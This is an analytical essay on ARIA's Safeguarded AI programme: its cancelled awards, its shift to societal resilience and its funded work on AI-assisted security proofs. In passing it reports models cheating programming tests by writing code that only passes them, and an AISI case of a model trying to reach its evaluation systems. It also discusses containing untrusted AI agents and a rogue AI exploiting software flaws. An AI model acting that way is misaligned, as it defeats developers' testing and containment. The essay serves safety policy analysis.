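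The application projects have mostly done groundwork. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA chose nine teams. One, led by the start-up HASH, studied how drug companies move medicines from factories to patients. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and looked for where guaranteed AI would be most useful. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says they are now working with industrial partners.

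Interviews are a sensible start, because a model of a supply chain needs to include what happens when a refrigerated lorry breaks down. But ARIA has not reported any reduction in costs or late deliveries from HASH's work, or any controller with a proven limit on its risk. The Oxford group working on electricity grids has published a coordination method but has not gone beyond test problems. None of the three sceptical claims has been refuted in the way davidad planned, and ARIA stopped the work aimed most directly at two of them before it could succeed or fail.

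### The machine-learning award

ARIA made its first cancellation in November 2025, dropping the £18 million machine-learning award. It had paid for a first phase in which up to five teams could spend three and a half months preparing bids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad recalls telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably select none of them. The chief technology officer asked whether they should simply stop, and davidad and the chief executive agreed.

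His reason was the speed of progress in AI. The last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. A specialist team would spend years teaching AI to write models and proofs, but he now expected general-purpose AI to learn much of this anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools that general-purpose AI would use.

The forecast was right about proofs, but it was a weaker reason to stop the rest of the work. The institution would also have trained controllers that were easy to verify, which AI companies have less reason to do because their customers mostly pay for performance. The claim that provably safe controllers can't compete therefore remains untested.

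Davidad also hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's open-source tools. A model can cheat on a programming exercise by writing code that only passes the tests. Cheating a proof checker is much harder, because the code must be correct in every case the specification covers. The better-trained models would then make the tools more useful. This plan would spread skill at formal reasoning to every company that wanted it, whereas davidad had intended to keep the programme's own machine-learning methods secret. But the tools were always going to be public, and the companies were already training models to write proofs.

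### A failed hypothesis and a new director

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications area, which would have funded guaranteed AI for physical systems such as grids. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than the agency had projected, which disproved its hypothesis that developers might keep the riskiest dual-use AI from the public. (Dual-use technology can serve both helpful and harmful purposes.)

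The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to customers. A company with a dangerous model would let people use it only through a gatekeeper, which would release solutions with guarantees. That could greatly reduce the risk if the alternative was to keep the model private. It reduces the risk much less once anyone can reach a similar model through an ordinary chat interface, since people who want to do harm will use that instead.

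ARIA's explanation is a good reason to give up on the adoption game. It is a less convincing reason to stop the physical demonstrations, because grid operators need reliable controllers whichever chatbots are public. Davidad had also argued in November that if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and that projects in information technology get results faster than projects that involve power stations. That argument is sound, but it means that ARIA chose the applications partly for their speed and postponed the harder question of whether guarantees can work for AI that acts on the physical world.

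By the end of April 2026 davidad had handed the programme to Nora Ammann and become its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as normal. Programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and davidad had served almost three. ARIA wants short terms to make directors decisive, including about ending projects that aren't working. Kathleen Fisher had become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She had earlier run HACMS, the US project that put verified software into a helicopter.

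The leadership may have changed again since. In mid-October 2026, ARIA's programme page listed Ammann as programme director. By early December, the team list did not include Ammann or any other programme director, although the page still announced Ammann's appointment.

### Resilience without an agreement

Ammann's May 2026 thesis replaces the original theory of how the programme would make the world safer. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society harder to damage ("societal resilience"). The programme now has two areas, tools and applications, and is due to end in late 2027.

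The clear advantage of the new aim is that nobody has to trust a rival. A water company that installs a more secure firewall is better protected even if no other company does the same. In the adoption game, by contrast, a developer who showed restraint alone got the worst payoff in the table. The disadvantage is that resilience doesn't give developers a reason to stop racing or to avoid building a dangerous AI, though it can reduce the damage such an AI does.

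Ammann expects the programme to have an effect in three ways: through the verified systems it pays for, through tools that others keep using, and through evidence that changes what engineers and governments think is possible. The third is a modest version of davidad's original hope. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends, so it is hard to judge the programme by what exists in 2026. Its effect also depends on somebody maintaining the tools, and Ammann lists how to arrange that as an open question.

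### The turn to cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for AI-assisted proofs about security software. In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that AI is making attacks cheaper. It notes that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws first. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter encouraging people to apply, Ammann supports this but thinks it isn't enough. AI helps attackers and defenders about equally to find flaws, but defenders then have to install each repair on old machines that they may not be able to switch off, and attackers can use the flaw until the repair is in place. A proof can also rule out a whole class of flaws, not just the one that a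 repair removes.

Events in October 2026 showed how disruptive the delay can be. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later the British government announced plans that included money for AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The episode supports ARIA's view of the danger, but it doesn't show that proofs could have prevented it, since the software involved is far larger than anything the programme has verified.

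ARIA's case for proofs is that they could give defenders the advantage against "pure cyber" attacks, which consist entirely of sending data to a machine, even though attackers have the advantage now. Such an attack works by making code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the code may do, and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

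The conclusion follows only if the specification is right and the proof covers enough of the system's lower layers, such as the compiler and the processor. A compiler can introduce faults when it translates correct source code into machine instructions, and a processor can leak secrets while following its instructions correctly. Attackers can still target any layer below the proof. ARIA wants to extend proofs to these layers, but notes that the behaviour of many processors is described only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

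The claim also covers only pure cyber attacks, which exclude tricking an employee, exploiting a badly configured system and tampering with a supplier's product. ARIA puts total losses at several trillion pounds a year, estimates that pure attacks account for 30–40% of them, and values a robust defence at a trillion pounds a year or more. Its figure for total losses in 2020 is £5 trillion, which would put the share from pure attacks at £1.5–2 trillion. That is the most a perfect defence could save, and the actual saving would probably be smaller because criminals who could no longer break the code would trick more employees.

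An example from Ammann's letter shows why it matters which property engineers choose to prove. Researchers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression program found on almost every computer, in the language Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that only copied files would meet it too. It also covers only files that the program itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file designed to break the decompressor. To show that the program is secure, engineers would have to identify and prove further properties.

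ARIA therefore pays people to attack what its teams build. In each eight-week cycle, a "blue team" spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent "red team", which can watch the work, then spends a week trying to break it. The last week is spent reviewing the proof and the choice of the next target. Fonseca and colleagues' study suggests that the attacks are worth paying for, since every bug they found was outside the verified protocols. A week without a successful attack would still be weak evidence that the component is safe, for the same reason that a short safety test of an AI model is weak evidence.

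ARIA had planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. It is now backing eight research projects with £22 million, on targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter, according to its funding page. The projects were to start from September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles. As of early December 2026, ARIA's programme page describes the projects' aims but gives no red-team results.

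### Is secure software an AI safety agenda?

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that it is. Secure software stops a machine from doing what its designers did not intend, but much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that do harm with permissions they already have.

The town's charging controller illustrates the difference. Suppose a hacker wants to overload the cable by telling all 4,000 cars to charge at once. Many power and water systems now connect over the internet instead of private wires, and davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect those connections. The grid company could install a firewall that passes on a command only if it carries the controller's digital signature, and prove that no sequence of data can get around this rule. The firewall would then block the hacker's forged commands.

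But if the AI controller itself sends the order, the signature is genuine and the firewall passes it on. Preventing this would require the proof from davidad's original design, which covers how the controller's actions affect the load on the cable. That proof requires a world model that includes demand, weather and chargers, while the firewall requires only a model of the software and the machine it runs on. ARIA's change of course therefore avoids the hardest part of the original proposal, which is also the part its critics thought least likely to work.

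One of ARIA's three replies is that a rogue AI would attack through the same flaws as a human hacker, so repairing them limits what it can do. This is correct, but repairing flaws would do little against an AI that persuades people or already runs important systems with their approval. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* likewise treats verified software as one of several defences society needs, and expects better AI to remove many, but not all, of the practical barriers to it.

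The second reply is containment, which bears directly on AI safety. Developers who test or use an agent they don't trust have to keep it inside its permitted environment. ARIA's targets include the software that runs AI models and the boundaries that confine AI agents. A proof that an agent can't escape through the software would help regardless of the agent's goals, and AISI's experience with a model that tried to reach its evaluation systems shows the need for this. The agent could still do harm through the channels its developers leave open, including its answers.

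ARIA also presents cybersecurity as a first step. Ammann's thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and still describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup. The programme may open another call for applications in 2027. Software is a reasonable place to start, because the code supplies most of the model. But success there would be little evidence that anybody can write a sound model of a grid or a hospital, and ARIA would have only months left to test that.

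The open agency survives mainly as a way of producing software. AI agents propose code and proofs, a small program checks the proofs, an independent team attacks the result, and people choose the next target every eight weeks. This process keeps Drexler's separate roles, limited steps and human choices, but it has no gatekeeper, at least for now. Most of the projects aim to give the world better software, and that doesn't require a powerful AI to get a guarantee before it acts.

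ARIA's long-term aim also differs from Drexler's in the role it gives people. ARIA hopes that guarantees will let AI work safely in fields that now need a person to oversee each step. People would instead work on specifications and assumptions, which makes sense only if they can judge those well.

The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but Ammann also acknowledges that how much they can do still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Ammann therefore keeps under review whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Davidad had proposed guarantees because he did not think training and testing could make AI safe, but the programme he started now relies partly on models that developers have made safe enough by those methods.
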